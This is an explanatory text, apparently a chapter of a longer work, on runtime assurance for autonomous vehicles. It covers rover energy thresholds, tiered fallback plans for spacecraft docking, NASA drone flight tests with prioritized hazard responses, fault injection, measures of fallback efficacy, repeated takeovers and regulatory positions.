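E₁ is the most energy the rover could use before the planner's next check, E₂ is the energy it needs to turn round, E₃ is enough energy to undo the movement before that check, and E₄ is what the rover has used since the last station. In the simulation, the first three add up to about 5.6 units, the battery holds 100 units and ε is zero. A rover that has used 20 units since the last station therefore turns back when its battery falls to about 25.6 units.

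The two fallbacks have to start together. The ordinary navigation controller has no guaranteed limit on energy use, so if only the planner switched, the rover might take a long route to the station and run out of power on the way. Phan and colleagues prevent this with a direct signal from the planner's monitor to the navigation switch, which they call coordinated switching. A false battery reading would then switch off two working controllers at once. A third Simplex unit, nested inside the ordinary navigation controller, stops the rover before it hits an obstacle.

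In the simulated run, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of energy and reached the station with 0.07. The threshold was hardly more cautious than necessary, but the rover would have run out if the return had taken 0.3% more energy, so a real rover would need a positive ε. The proofs also assume that the rover can stop instantly and that obstacles never move, which is why the path already travelled counts as safe.

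### Giving up capability in steps

A designer can also rank fallbacks by how restrictive they are. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) describes four plans for a spacecraft approaching another. Plans C and D are "latched", meaning they stay in force until a specified condition is met.

| Plan | Who or what is in control | What the spacecraft can still do |
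|---|---|---|
| A | The main controller | Dock normally |
| B | The main controller, with a filter that changes or replaces unsafe commands | Dock, perhaps more slowly |
| C | A backup controller, latched | Wait in a safe orbit near the other spacecraft |
| D | A last-resort safe mode, latched | Keep its antenna towards the Earth and its solar panels towards the Sun |

Plan B enforces a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. With the values in the paper, the limit is about 4.3 m/s at 1 km, 0.6 m/s at 100 m and 0.2 m/s on contact. A separate limit of 10 m/s applies along each axis. If the spacecraft breaks both limits at once, one of the filters prioritizes the distance-based limit, because it is the one that prevents a crash.

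If Plan B isn't enough, or an operator wants time to investigate something odd, Plan C steers the spacecraft into an orbit that loops around the other spacecraft without using fuel. Plan D is meant to prevent the complete loss of the spacecraft. Dunlap and colleagues simulated four versions of the Plan B filter, but did not simulate switching from one plan to the next.

An unnecessary takeover disrupts docking more with each step. An unnecessary correction under Plan B might delay docking by seconds. One loop of the Plan C orbit takes about 102 minutes, and an unnecessary Plan D could end the attempt. The later plans therefore need stronger evidence before they start, unless waiting for it would risk losing the spacecraft.

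Suppose monitors take over on 20 of every 1,000 delivery drone flights. If every takeover led to an immediate landing, the drones would complete 980 deliveries. If 18 of the 20 needed only a brief hover before the drone could continue, they would complete 998. An assessment should therefore record whether the vehicle stayed safe and how much of its job it could still do after each takeover.

### Coverage, combinations and transitions

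To assess the whole arrangement, engineers can start with a table that shows which monitor and fallback cover each operating condition. Each fallback must also suit the hazard that its monitor detects, as this invented drone example shows.

| Condition | Monitor | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fields, satellite navigation working | Geofence | Turn back | Covered |
| Open fields, satellite navigation lost | Signal quality | Land immediately | Covered |
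| Crowd below, satellite navigation lost | Signal quality | Land immediately | Gap, because landing is dangerous |
| New crane that is not on the map | None | Hover | Gap, because nothing detects the crane |

A table of single conditions doesn't cover combinations or sequences of them. Six hazards form 15 pairs, and either hazard in a pair can come first. Four modes, such as Plans A to D, have 12 potential transitions between them, since each mode could lead to three others. Some of these transitions should be impossible, and tests have to confirm that they are. Engineers also need to check moves from one fallback to another, such as when a battery alarm arrives while a drone is hovering beside a building. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend verifying that the fallback is safe from every viable state in which the monitor might start it.

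Few of these situations will arise by chance in a short test programme, so engineers deliberately create failures or false signals, a method called fault injection. Neogi and colleagues report that the NASA drone's software had more than 90,000 possible test cases. The team identified 472 as relevant failure cases and removed duplicates, which left 92. They ran all 92 with flight logs and a simulation tool, corrected the design errors they found, and repeated the tests with independent verification of the results. In separate tests, they fed the selection software simulated failures and warnings from seven categories of Safeguard alarm.

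The engineers made the work manageable by selecting the cases they judged relevant, but this excluded more than 99% of the possible cases. The result therefore depends on whether they judged correctly. Faults in shared parts deserve particular attention, because a test that disables one monitor at a time can't show that a single bad sensor disables three monitors.

### NASA's flights with several hazards

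NASA then tested the arrangement in two flight campaigns with small drones at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, which Ancel, Moore and colleagues report in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it could command a commercial autopilot to carry out its decisions.

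Each monitor recommended a manoeuvre, and the system chose the one with the highest priority.

| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails | Land immediately | 1 |
| Less than 200 seconds of battery left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Fly to an assigned landing point | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |
| Drone might crash onto people | Nothing, assigned landing point or immediate landing, depending on the estimated risk | Depends on the response |

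A further check confirmed that the autopilot could carry out the chosen manoeuvre in its current state. For example, flying to a landing point requires working navigation, while an immediate landing is always allowed. The check never had to reject a command in flight, so its ability to do so was tested only in the laboratory.

The test range had no buildings or crowds, so the team added virtual ones to the drone's data. On one flight, the drone came too close to a virtual building twice and switched to a hover each time. Later it approached a dense crowd and a building at once, and the system chose the assigned landing point over the hover. The system chose an immediate landing when the drone was between two buildings and the estimated risk to people was even greater. All four choices matched the table. On a second flight, the system responded correctly to six hazards, including another combination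 of a crowd and a building.

During the second flight, the data link to the ground weakened unexpectedly, and the autopilot's own emergency function started flying the drone to a landing point before the research system had acted. The two systems did not conflict, but the event shows that an aircraft can contain a system that makes flight decisions outside the arbitration function's control. Ancel and colleagues planned further tests in 2024 on coordinating their system with one that avoids other aircraft.

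The flights are good evidence that the software chose the manoeuvre in its table and that the autopilot responded, but weaker evidence that the table was right. The safety pilot took back control after each manoeuvre began, and the tests did not aim to measure how well the autopilot carried it out. A simulated strong wind kept the estimated chance of losing control high throughout. Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual hazards gave good verification but not full validation.

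The fallbacks were also modes of the same commercial autopilot that the system was monitoring, so a command to land might have had no effect if that autopilot had lost control of the drone. Ancel and colleagues note that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller for this case.

### Measuring what a fallback achieves

Neogi and colleagues propose "assurance efficacy" as a measure of whether a response reduces risk. For a given hazard, it compares the risk with and without the response. The value applies to a particular arrangement, because a good landing manoeuvre achieves little if the monitor detects the hazard too late.

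The measure can't always rank two responses. One may make a crash less likely while another makes it less severe, and Neogi and colleagues treat the two as incomparable even if they reduce the risk by the same amount.

A system that picks the response with the largest total reduction in hazard scores can also choose badly. Suppose hazard X could kill people and has a score of 10, while hazard Y could only damage the drone and has a score of 8. One response reduces X to 4, which removes the danger of death, and leaves Y at 8. Another reduces X only to 9 and Y to 1. The system would choose the second response because its total reduction is larger, 8 against 6, even though people could still die.

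Neogi and colleagues are wary of putting numbers on the measure because designers of a new kind of aircraft have little data to check them against. They suggest that simplicity may be a useful sign. One independent response to one hazard may be more effective than several that need complicated logic to choose between them, which is a reason not to add monitors without limit.

### Repeated takeovers

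Assessment has to continue once the vehicle is in service. The 2017 edition of F3269 advises treating repeated takeovers in one mission as a warning sign, and a simple calculation supports this. If takeovers were independent and happened on average once in 100 missions, three or more would occur in the same mission about once in six million missions. A mission with that many takeovers is therefore much more likely to reflect a lasting cause than chance.

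The cause may not be the controller. If the takeovers keep happening on one vehicle, a sensor on that vehicle may be failing. If they happen to many vehicles at the same place, the map or the threshold may be wrong, and if they begin after an update, the new software is the likely cause. The record should therefore include which monitor triggered and which others were close to triggering, because otherwise a false alarm could be mistaken for a fault in the controller. Replaying the events in a simulator can then help show which takeovers were justified. ASTM also advises manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers, because they undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient.

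### What regulators accept

Regulators have mostly dealt with runtime assurance through existing rules and joint research. When ASTM prepared the 2021 edition of F3269, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with unassured functions. In 2022, Neogi and colleagues wrote that traditional certification did not usually give credit for runtime assurance. A developer who added a monitor could therefore still have to provide most of the usual evidence.

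The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's requirements for drones in its "specific" category depend on the risk of the planned operation. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a monitor can reduce this risk by enforcing limits on, for example, height, speed or area. The German cargo drone described earlier takes this approach with its geofence. The approach is easier to apply to a drone over empty fields than to an airliner, because the drone's risk is already low.

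In the United States, the FAA has worked with NASA and the Department of Defense on EVAA to inform its certification guidelines. Brat and Pai, both NASA researchers, wrote their recommendations for the same purpose, but the recommendations do not bind the FAA. Brat and Pai would require the monitoring arrangement to be at least as well assured as the system it supervises, and would still require that system to be assured. This is stricter than F3269, which sets no minimum assurance level for the controller.

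Brat and Pai also want developers to identify the hazards that the monitor introduces and include them in the safety analysis of the whole aircraft. Developers who did this would have to account for dangerous wrongful takeovers before the aircraft entered service, including those that arise only when two monitors trigger together.
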